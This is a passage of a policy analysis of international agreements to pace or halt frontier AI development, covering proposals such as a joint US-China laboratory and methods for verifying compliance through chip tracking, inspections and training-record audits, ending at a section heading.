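Some people who build frontier models want governments to be able to slow development without necessarily stopping it. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

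The letter's request is modest, since the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a call to prepare for later coordination without changing the current pace. Altman came closer to endorsing a slowdown after the Hugging Face break-in, when he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios.

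The US government can already delay or suspend access to American models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Such measures mainly affect who can use a model. Unless they also apply inside AI companies, developers can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the automated research that worries the signatories would continue.

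An international speed limit would have to specify how large a training run each country may do. Suppose the largest American training run uses four times as much compute as the largest Chinese one. If each country may double its largest run every year, and both do, the American run will still be four times as large after three years, and the absolute gap will have grown eightfold. China would probably reject a rule that preserved the American lead. If the rule instead set one ceiling for both countries, starting at the American level and doubling every year, China could catch up. But it would need many more chips, and the United States would have to accept losing its lead.

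Slower progress could still help both countries. If Chinese developers always took four months to copy an American advance, lengthening the doubling time of capabilities from four months to a year would cut the American advantage from a factor of two to about 1.26 (2^(4/12)). The trailing country would have less reason to fear a sudden defeat, and negotiators would have more time to offer compensation for any shift in power. But an agreement to slow progress works only if governments can measure how fast AI is improving. A company could stay below a compute ceiling while using its models to find better algorithms, so governments might also have to monitor how companies use AI in research. Scher and colleagues expect this to be harder than monitoring training.

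### A joint laboratory

The United States and China would have much less reason to race for an advantage in AI if they always had the same model. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) starts from the fact that software costs almost nothing to copy. A country that falls behind can catch up at once if the leader shares its model. But each country would have to trust the other not to share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

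They therefore propose merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek. The joint laboratory would recruit the best researchers from both countries, and the governments would direct their AI investments to it. It would build one base model and train it further into an American and a Chinese version, each adapted to that country's politics and values. As long as the laboratory remained the best in the world, each government would know that it had access to the most advanced AI.

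Equal models would be of little use to a country that could not run them. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the United States and China to split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally. This would be a very large concession by the United States. If the split covered all of the two countries' AI compute, then on Epoch AI's figures the American share of the world total would fall from 72 to 41 per cent, and China's would rise from about 10 to 41 per cent. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips moves US policy away from such a split.

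The laboratory would not prevent secret national projects, and it might make them easier. A government could take home the shared model and what its researchers had learned, then have a small team improve the model. The team would only need to add something the rival lacked, without repeating the laboratory's work. The two countries would therefore still need to check for hidden projects, as they would under a halt.

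Misuse is another concern. The Chinese government could adapt its version for surveillance and censorship, and American researchers might refuse to help build it. Either government could also use the model against a third country. Goldstein and Salib expect military parity to make war between the two powers less likely, but parity would not protect countries outside the partnership.

Even between the partners, parity would not guarantee crisis stability. If the shared model helped both sides find missile launchers or disable command networks, each might do better by striking first. The laboratory would have to keep such capabilities out of both versions, or the governments would have to protect their nuclear forces in other ways.

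The joint laboratory's advantage for safety is more convincing. Without a rival laboratory about to overtake it, it could spend more time on testing. But it would have to stay ahead of every private developer to keep both governments' confidence, so it could slow down only if those developers did too. Some proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed solve this by allowing only an international laboratory to train the largest models. Their own treaty would not exempt such a laboratory from supervision.

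### Can a limit spare civilian AI?

Goldstein and Salib prefer sharing because they think AI disarmament is a "nonstarter". When countries give up nuclear weapons, they can spend the money on housing or health care. A frontier model can help wage war, but it can also speed up science and cure diseases. A country that gave it up would therefore lose benefits that may be greater than its military value.

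Supporters of limits can reply that a treaty need not mean giving up AI in general. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and would exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and other narrow uses. Existing models probably still have much unrealised value, since most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no effect on productivity. The nuclear comparison also supports limits more than Goldstein and Salib suggest, because nuclear technology has civilian uses too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble, lets countries produce nuclear power under inspection.

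The reply is weaker on future benefits. If a cure requires a model more capable than today's, a halt would delay it. The MIRI draft would also restrict less capable systems, since its threshold is below the size of many models from 2025. A higher threshold would allow more useful work but leave less margin for error about when models become dangerous.

How long a halt is worthwhile depends on the size of the danger and the value of what people would forgo. Suppose a halt would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, and each year of delay would lose 1 per cent of the future's value. The halt would then be worthwhile for up to about five years. If it reduced the risk from only 6 per cent to 5 per cent, the limit would be about one year. A government that thinks the risk is negligible would refuse any halt on these grounds, though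 it might still want one to prevent its rival from becoming dominant.

Goldstein and Salib have therefore shown that a halt could mean giving up very large benefits, but not that it is impossible. A conditional treaty would preserve most of those benefits for as long as tests find no serious danger. Once tests do find one, the countries in the treaty would face the same choice between safety and the benefits of continuing.

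### Containing particular dangers

Steven Adler, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, thinks building powerful AI first would not be enough to keep the United States safe. If China later built an AI that could disrupt American nuclear command and control even a small percentage of the time, an American AI that could do the same to China more reliably would be little help. China has the same reason to worry about American systems. Adler concludes that both countries have an interest in "containment", which means preventing each other from ever developing certain kinds of AI.

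He proposes treaties that would let each side confirm that the other was not developing them. Verification methods have received very little study, and he wants governments to invest heavily in them. He also wants the two countries to cooperate on safety standards and make the world less vulnerable to powerful AI, so that less would depend on who was ahead.

A ban on AI that can disable nuclear forces would deal with crisis stability more directly than a general limit on compute, because it would address the main reason to fear a first strike. Both countries could continue to compete in medicine or commerce. However, the dangerous skills may be hard to separate from useful ones. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also look for flaws in a military network. Developers may learn what a model can do only after training it, and neither country would want to show the other how its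 model performs against nuclear systems.

Containment is also easier to negotiate if both countries accept the same restriction, including whichever is ahead. An American government might expect China to stop while the United States continued its own work, but Adler thinks China might not yield unless the United States had a dominant lead, which is far from certain.

### Trading restraint for access

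A country that expects to lose from a limit could accept it in exchange for something else. In a US-Chinese bargain, access to chips is the most obvious thing to offer China. Under the MIRI draft, members could normally sell chips to one another, as long as monitors approved and tracked each transfer. China would regain access to American chips that it cannot buy now, and American companies would regain a large market. The chips would go to monitored facilities, where their owners could run existing models but not train forbidden ones.

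Scholefield and colleagues discuss similar incentives for other countries. Members could share AI technology with states that do not develop frontier models. In another proposal they review, an international organisation would certify countries that enforce common standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. If the United States and China both took part, staying out would be expensive.

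Regular deliveries of AI chips are a better incentive to comply than a single large concession. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a supplier can penalize a violation by stopping deliveries. A buyer of chip-making equipment could keep producing chips long after it had stopped complying, so Scher and colleagues would make transfers of equipment depend on the Executive Council's consent. Chip deliveries become a weaker incentive as China's own chips improve. The buyer also has to trust the supplier. After the reversals over the H20 and H200, the Chinese government might expect a later American president to stop the deliveries even if China kept its promises.

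### Who would hold the power?

Most of these designs would give a few people a great deal of control over an important technology. Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese governments could veto changes to the rules, and their inspectors would decide who may train medium-sized models in member countries. Governments would also track researchers. A joint laboratory would give two governments control of the world's best model and perhaps most of its AI compute.

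Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that an unrestrained race is more dangerous because the first superintelligence might leave between one and ten people at a private company in control of the most powerful technology. That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is possible soon and its developers can control it. If superintelligence is not possible soon, governments would be conducting surveillance to prevent a danger that remained hypothetical. Narrow legal powers, published reports and independent courts could reduce the risk of abuse, but China's courts are not independent of its ruling party.

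A joint laboratory is harder to defend on this point, because it would create the powerful system. Two governments that shared that system could not easily dominate each other, but they could agree to dominate everyone else. A conditional treaty would leave development with many companies and give safety institutes the power to stop a model, but not to use it.

### The designs compared

The last two columns of the table assume that both countries mostly comply, and note where suspicion or a dispute could reverse the effect.

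| Design | What is limited | Who gains | What must be verified | Crisis stability | Arms-race stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and research into stronger general AI | Both countries if the danger is real, especially the one behind | Location and use of chips, new production, researchers' work | Better while trust lasts, but suspected cheating could lead to strikes | Much better |
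| Conditional treaty | Models that safety institutes judge too dangerous | Governments unsure about timing, and the trailing country during a pause | Size of training runs and honesty of tests | Slightly better, though a disputed verdict could cause a crisis | Little change before a pause, better during one |
| Pacing | Speed of development | The leader under equal growth rates, the follower under a common ceiling | Growth in compute and AI's role in research | Somewhat better, with fewer sudden shifts in power | Somewhat better |
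| Joint laboratory | Each country's lead in models and compute | China gains compute, and both gain assurance against falling behind | Absence of better secret projects, division of compute | Uncertain, because equal capability does not protect nuclear forces | Much better if there are no secret projects |
| Containment | Specific capabilities, such as disabling nuclear command and control | Both nuclear powers | Absence of those capabilities | Potentially much better | Little change outside the banned capabilities |
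| Restraint for access | Whatever the recipient agrees to give up | The recipient gains chips or technology, the supplier gains security and sales | The promised restraint and the use of delivered chips | Depends on the limit it supports | Better while the recipient needs the supplier |

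## Could compliance be checked, and what does past arms control suggest?

Governments could probably check a limit on the largest AI projects if they let inspectors into their data centres. A limit that also covered much smaller projects would be harder to check, and so would a rule about how armed forces use AI. States have often rejected inspections because they feared what else the inspectors would learn.

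### Why states refuse inspection

Rivals could save a lot of money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this mainly to a trade-off between transparency and security, because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn how to attack the state they are inspecting. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but they consider this incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look wherever it wanted.

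In their model, one state may arm secretly while another watches it. Suppose that an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability a, and that the watching state detects a failed attempt with probability d. Success brings a gain of G. The arming state also receives a reward R for keeping the agreement, which it loses if the attempt succeeds or its rival detects it. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, the state complies if

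(a + d(1 − a)) × R ≥ aG − k

With R = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.2, a state whose attempts succeed 10 per cent of the time complies as long as its rival would detect at least a third of the failures. If attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time, the rival must detect nearly 90 per cent of failures. Monitoring therefore has to be much better for a technology that a state can develop quickly.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In practice, inspections reveal more. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors could not be sure that Iraq had given up its forbidden weapons without searching Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam also lived in them, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection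 teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed visits to sites connected to Saddam's personal security. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology and radar. For the 1987 treaty, American negotiators devised a sensor at a missile factory's exit that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

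Such devices help only governments that want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to an agreement in principle before enforcement becomes the main issue. Coe and Vaynman accept that domestic opponents can block a treaty, but think they are persuasive mainly because states refuse inspections strict enough to deter cheating. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarised by New Books Network, Vaynman gives politics a larger role and argues that social unrest or a change of leadership can make arms control possible.

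### Where AI fits

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, but some are much harder to inspect than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies on two dimensions in *Dual Use Deception*. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and the harder this is, the more closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and the wider the use, the more inspectors will see beyond what they need to check.

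| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects | Warships: possible if states rely on spying or restrict inspections |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear technology: possible with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: a "dead zone" |

Satellites became harder to control by agreement as their uses grew. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit and saw no need for inspections, because satellites had few uses and observers could tell the different kinds apart. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and both armed forces and shipping companies depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to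 cover the Space Shuttle, and the Americans could find no acceptable way to prove it was harmless.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI unless inspectors can examine its inner workings. They also expect governments to refuse such inspections, because their armed forces and industries will widely use the same methods. This is a prediction, since their data set covers weapons but not components or supporting technologies. The prediction is convincing for AI in weapons such as drones, which Kahl thought inspectors could hardly check without exposing military secrets.

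Training a frontier model is a much narrower activity than using AI. It requires thousands of specialised chips, only a few companies do it, and most of the buildings involved contain few military secrets. However, outsiders cannot easily tell a forbidden training run from permitted work. Large training runs are therefore closer to nuclear technology, for which states have accepted intrusive inspections.

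Inspections of commercial data centres will reveal more about the work of armed forces and intelligence agencies if that work moves there. A government could put secret work in separate buildings and keep inspectors out, but those buildings would then be the best place to cheat. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran left a similar gap, since inspectors closely monitored reactors and enrichment plants but not military bases. Such a gap would be more tolerable in an AI agreement if inspectors could show that few chips had gone into the closed buildings.

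Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour when they cannot check capabilities, for example by banning certain attacks and watching for their effects. A state could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be acceptable for a cyberattack on a bank, but it would be too late if the violation gave a rival a decisive strategic advantage.

### Counting the chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' task into four questions.

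- Did the declared work really produce the models and outputs that the developer says it did?
- Do those models, and the data and code behind them, obey the rules?
- Does the declared work account for all the computing in known data centres?
- Does anyone have hidden data centres, or large numbers of hidden chips?

A state that cheats will do so where inspectors are least able to detect it, so excellent monitoring of known sites is of little use if inspectors miss a hidden one.

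*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and it is hard to tell from outside which of them contain AI chips. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several sites. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the plant, visit data centres to check that it is there, and leave cameras to show whether anyone removes it.

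Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If 2 per cent of the chips on a data centre's list were missing, a sample of 150 from the list would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.98^150).

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem, because nobody has kept a central record of them. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 differ by enough to fill about 130 undeclared clusters of 10,000 H100s. Its median estimates imply that China had about two million H100 equivalents in all, so an inventory that was 99 per cent complete would still miss 20,000.

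Satellites and electricity records can help find the largest sites. Scher and Thiergart think a search might work for data centres with more than 50,000 AI chips but would be unreliable for smaller ones. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs roughly 14 megawatts with cooling, and a government could hide it in a factory that already used more power than that. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

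Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would show the chip's maximum distance from that server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key. A government that extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state.

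### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, but they could check the training records. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and code that produced each change. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the computation on a separate computer and compare the results. If the records for 5 per cent of the intervals were false, checking 60 intervals would expose at least one false record with a probability of about 95 per cent (1 − 0.95^60). Both countries would have to trust the separate computer not to leak the model, and a developer might still invent data and code that passed the test.

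These records cover only the work that the developer has declared. To check whether the same chips did other work, inspectors could compare the declared computing with the total that the data centre could have done, estimated from measurements such as power use. Small errors in this estimate matter. Over 30 days, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and working at 40 per cent of capacity, perform about 10^26 operations. A 5 per cent error could hide 5 × 10^24 operations, which is a twentieth of a 10^26 limit but five times the 10^24 limit in the MIRI draft treaty.

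More precise methods require special equipment. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so that a secure computer could compare it with the declared work. Security features inside the chips could log the chips' activity. Some Nvidia chips can already run software in a sealed environment, which might allow inspectors to test a model without copying it. Each side would have to be certain that the other had not hidden a way to falsify the results, and a country that buys its chips from a rival's companies would have particular reason to worry.

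Scher and Thiergart also favour a simpler measure that limits what chips can do instead of recording it. Inspectors would leave fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but allow only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text contains little data. But it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run, which requires chips to exchange far more data.

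Large AI projects employ many engineers, who may notice breaches that instruments miss. Inspectors could interview them or offer protection and rewards to those who report a breach. Baker and colleagues regard these methods as the nearest to being ready, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal those people are. The methods would probably work better in the United States, where employees can talk to journalists, than in China, where a whistleblower would risk prison. American society was also more open than Soviet society during the Cold War, which led the United States to demand inspections and the Soviet Union to resist them.

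| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and physical inspection | Available now, with a registry possible within a year | Misses chips that nobody registered |
| Satellites, power records and spying | Available now | May miss smaller sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Available now | Participants may lie or stay silent |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Restricts legitimate training too |
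| Secure devices added to existing chips | One to two years to develop, about a year to make and install | Both sides must trust the device |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Needs research and a jointly trusted computer | Fake records might pass |
| Security features in new chips | At least two years to develop, more than a year to replace older chips | Manufacturers might hide flaws in them |

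Scher and Thiergart roughly estimated these times in November 2024, assuming that somebody pays for the work. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed secure chip designs, network taps and jointly trusted computers among the unsolved problems.

Baker and colleagues group verification methods into six layers: features built into chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. If each had a 50% chance of revealing a breach and their failures were independent, one breach in 64 would escape all six. The real chance of escape would be higher, because a government can frighten whistleblowers, coach interviewees and falsify records at the same time. Scher and Thiergart put more weight on access, arguing that inspectors who can enter data centres can often do without the missing technology.

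### The hidden cluster

Suppose a government hides 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and working at 40 per cent of capacity. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 290 days, and a run of 10^24 would take about three. Chips such as the H100 can run about 2.5 times faster if the developer uses less precise numbers and keeps the chips busier, which would reduce these times to about 116 days and just over one day.

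The kind of inspection that can work depends on how long a run takes. If inspectors visited a site on random days, once a month on average, they would almost certainly arrive during a 290-day run but would have only about a 10 per cent chance of arriving during a three-day run. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, aims to detect within about a month the loss of material that a state could quickly turn into a bomb. With a limit of 10^24, a month would be long enough for ten forbidden runs.

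Visits would therefore be too slow to enforce the lower limit. Inspectors would have to make sure that no such cluster existed, and even 100 hidden chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about 290 days. This is why the MIRI draft sets its limit for unmonitored clusters as low as 16 H100s. The draft also requires more than the six layers can guarantee, because Baker and colleagues designed them for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand chips running for two months would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the draft's limit.

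A limit of 10^26 would be much easier to check, but it would permit more capable models, and governments would have to lower it as developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute. In choosing a threshold, governments therefore have to weigh the risk from the models they permit against the risk of violations they fail to detect.

### How much warning before breakout?

Inspection reduces the danger of breakout only if it leaves other countries enough time to act. That time is how long the violator needs, minus how long the others take to detect the violation and agree on a response. If they detected a secret 290-day training run after 30 days and argued for another 60, they would have 200 days left to act, but a three-day run would finish before they detected it.

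A state could also openly break the agreement by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. With enough chips, it could exceed a compute limit within hours or days. Other governments would then no longer know how much progress it was making.

Nuclear breakout has usually been slower. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Slow connections between groups of chips could give more warning of an AI breakout, since the violator would have to rewire its data centres before training a large model. Without such a delay, each country would have reason to keep a team and a plan ready for its own breakout. The other would see these preparations and trust the agreement less, which would weaken arms-race stability.

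Monitoring may also stop for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency arrangements a year after it invaded Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly halt monitoring under an AI agreement.

Even clear evidence of a violation may not produce a response. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington avoids confronting violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The American reaction to a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk partly supports this. The United States complained for years that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, but stayed in the treaty. The complaints eventually had an effect, though, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation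 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

### What past agreements suggest

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to control nuclear energy. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect all countries. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

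The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had the atomic bomb. A halt to AI development could put China in a similar position if inspections began while American companies kept their better models. Simultaneous steps would be easier for China to accept, although the United States could not give up what its engineers already knew.

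The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much less trust. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each of capital ships, the largest warships, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries also promised to build no new capital ships for ten years. The treaty had no inspections, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide from spies and newspapers. It restrained the construction of capital ships for more than a decade, but the navies competed in cruisers, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

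The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how few military supplies it had. One minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard". An AI laboratory may have a similar reason to refuse inspection if its models are weaker than its rivals believe.

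The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in 1972. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The other, the ABM Treaty, allowed each superpower two missile defense sites with up to 100 interceptors each, later reduced to one site. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A proposal for a similar freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the Soviet Union's move to underground missile silos, which looked nothing like its civilian launch sites. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments could make AI agreements easier to check by changing what they build, for example by keeping training and everyday services in separate data centres.

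SALT I also had a large loophole. It limited launchers but not the warheads on each missile, so both arsenals grew. A limit on chips could likewise encourage developers to get more from each chip. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage together when it negotiated this treaty. The American wish to stay ahead in AI therefore does not rule out an agreement, provided China also expects to gain.

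The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, bans the development and production of biological weapons but has no inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. In 1979 anthrax from a secret Soviet weapons programme leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Countries later drafted an agreement to add inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence research and business secrets.

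Biological arms control is the most discouraging precedent for a ban on dangerous AI research. A small team can do biological work in a laboratory that looks civilian, and AI researchers can test an algorithm with equipment that is even harder to spot. The precedent is less worrying for large training runs, which require industrial facilities that inspectors can count.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. The others gave up the right to acquire them, kept their civilian nuclear industries and accepted IAEA inspections. Nearly every country has joined, and only nine have nuclear weapons today. But before 1991 Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger inspection agreement that gives it access to more places.

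The treaty also shows that a state may benefit from being inspected. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they recognised that inspections would make a Soviet attack less likely by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb. Inspections of AI projects could similarly reduce the risk of an attack in a crisis. The treaty's bargain would be harder to apply to AI because it was unequal. China would probably not accept a treaty that let only the United States train the most powerful models, though the two countries might together offer other states a treaty that let only China and the United States do so.

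### Where the comparison with AI fails

Like enriched uranium, chips are hard to make, come from a few factories, and are needed in large quantities for a dangerous project, which makes compliance easier to check. A finished model is easier to hide. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about one terabyte if each number takes one byte, so it fits on a hand-sized drive. Inspectors could watch a missile being cut up, but they could never prove that nobody had kept a copy of a deleted model. An agreement can still control the chips needed to run the model for millions of users, but it is much less likely to stop a small group from running one copy.

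Inspecting algorithms can expose trade secrets. Satellites could count Soviet silos without revealing how to build a better missile, but an inspector who reads a laboratory's training code may quickly learn its most valuable secret, and the laboratory cannot undo that. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state has complied, but warn that a rival may penetrate the neutral body. Scher and Thiergart imagine giving the job to an AI system that both sides trust, which could examine the code, report its finding and then erase the information. Building such a system would require confidence in AI that the agreement's supporters generally say does not yet exist.

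Private ownership would not necessarily prevent inspections. American companies would fight rules that exposed their secrets. Chemical firms did the same when governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but they won limits on the inspections and the treaty went ahead. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that commercial sites are easier to open to inspectors than military ones, because they hold fewer secrets that would help an attacker. This advantage would shrink if governments took over the leading laboratories or filled their data centres with military work.

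## Is there a limited time in which an agreement is possible?

The time for some kinds of agreement is probably limited. Inspectors can enforce a limit on AI by counting chips only while dangerous models need many of them. Once developers learn to train such models with fewer chips, they will not forget how. Political conditions can improve after getting worse, so governments that miss one opportunity may get another. People who urge haste rely on at least five different arguments, not all of which are consistent with each other.

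### Neither side knows who will win

Rivals may agree to share power while each still thinks it could lose. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each government values every tenfold increase equally, so losing nearly everything would hurt it far more than doubling its share would help. If p is the American chance of winning, the United States would value the gamble as much as a guaranteed 10^(4p) units, and China would value it as much as a guaranteed 10^(4(1−p)) units.

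At even odds, each government would prefer any guaranteed share above 100 units to the gamble, so the gain from a deal is 9,800 units, or 98 per cent of the total. The gain falls to 60 per cent if one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and to 9 per cent if it has a 99 per cent chance. Both would accept an even split as long as neither side's chance of winning exceeds about 92 per cent.

Waiting reduces the average gain from a deal, even though the odds can move either way. Suppose the American chance is 80 per cent and will soon change to either 61 or 99 per cent, with equal probability. A deal now would gain 84 per cent of the total, but a deal after the change would gain 53 per cent on average.

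These results depend heavily on how much the governments fear losing. If they valued every unit equally, they would gain nothing from a deal. If they valued resources by their square root, an intermediate case, they would accept an even split only while neither side's chance of winning exceeded about 70 per cent. They must also agree on the odds. If each believed it had a 95 per cent chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,300 of the 10,000 units. Such optimism is plausible. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, cited by VOA, says China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

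Enforcement is also difficult, because a side that later became sure of winning could break the deal. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at matching rates, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce the deal. Neither government has tested anything like this.

### Inspectors can still count the chips

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. He works at MIRI, whose researchers also drafted the treaty for a halt. He notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips but running the finished model takes only a few, so a limit works best at the training stage.

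Better methods reduce the number of chips that training requires. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs 10,000 chips today will need 10,000/g^t after t years, assuming the same kind of chip and the same training time. The last column of the table shows when the requirement would fall to 16 chips, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

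| Yearly efficiency gain | Chips needed after three years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1,250 | 9.3 |
| 3-fold | 370 | 5.9 |
| 6-fold | 46 | 3.6 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 2.8 |
| 20-fold | 1 or 2 | 2.1 |

Researchers disagree widely about the rate of algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year, based on the falling cost of running open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how the author combines the same data, and he expects about 20-fold over the next year.

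The rate may also change. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more chips or researchers. AI did so in 49 per cent of the simulations, including none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. If efficiency is already improving quickly, the table may overstate how much time governments have.

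The most capable systems may still need large clusters. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that a better training method lets a developer with few chips reach an existing capability and lets a developer with many chips reach a new one. By the time the smaller developer matches the larger one's earlier systems, the larger one has built better ones. Monitoring large clusters could therefore still keep either great power from secretly taking a decisive lead after it can no longer keep a particular dangerous capability from spreading.

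A limit on large training runs might also slow the efficiency gains, because some methods help much more at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a total gain of about eightfold for models trained with around 10^15 operations, whereas an earlier estimate for the whole field was 22,000-fold over a decade. Developers also save compute by training small models on the outputs of large ones, which requires somebody to train the large model first. Epoch AI warns, however, that the experiments on scale stopped at 10^18 operations, so the conclusions about today's models are a very long extrapolation. A cluster of 370 H100s could perform about 10^24 operations in three months, so a developer with one would probably still benefit from most of the gains already made.

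### Only about two dozen developers

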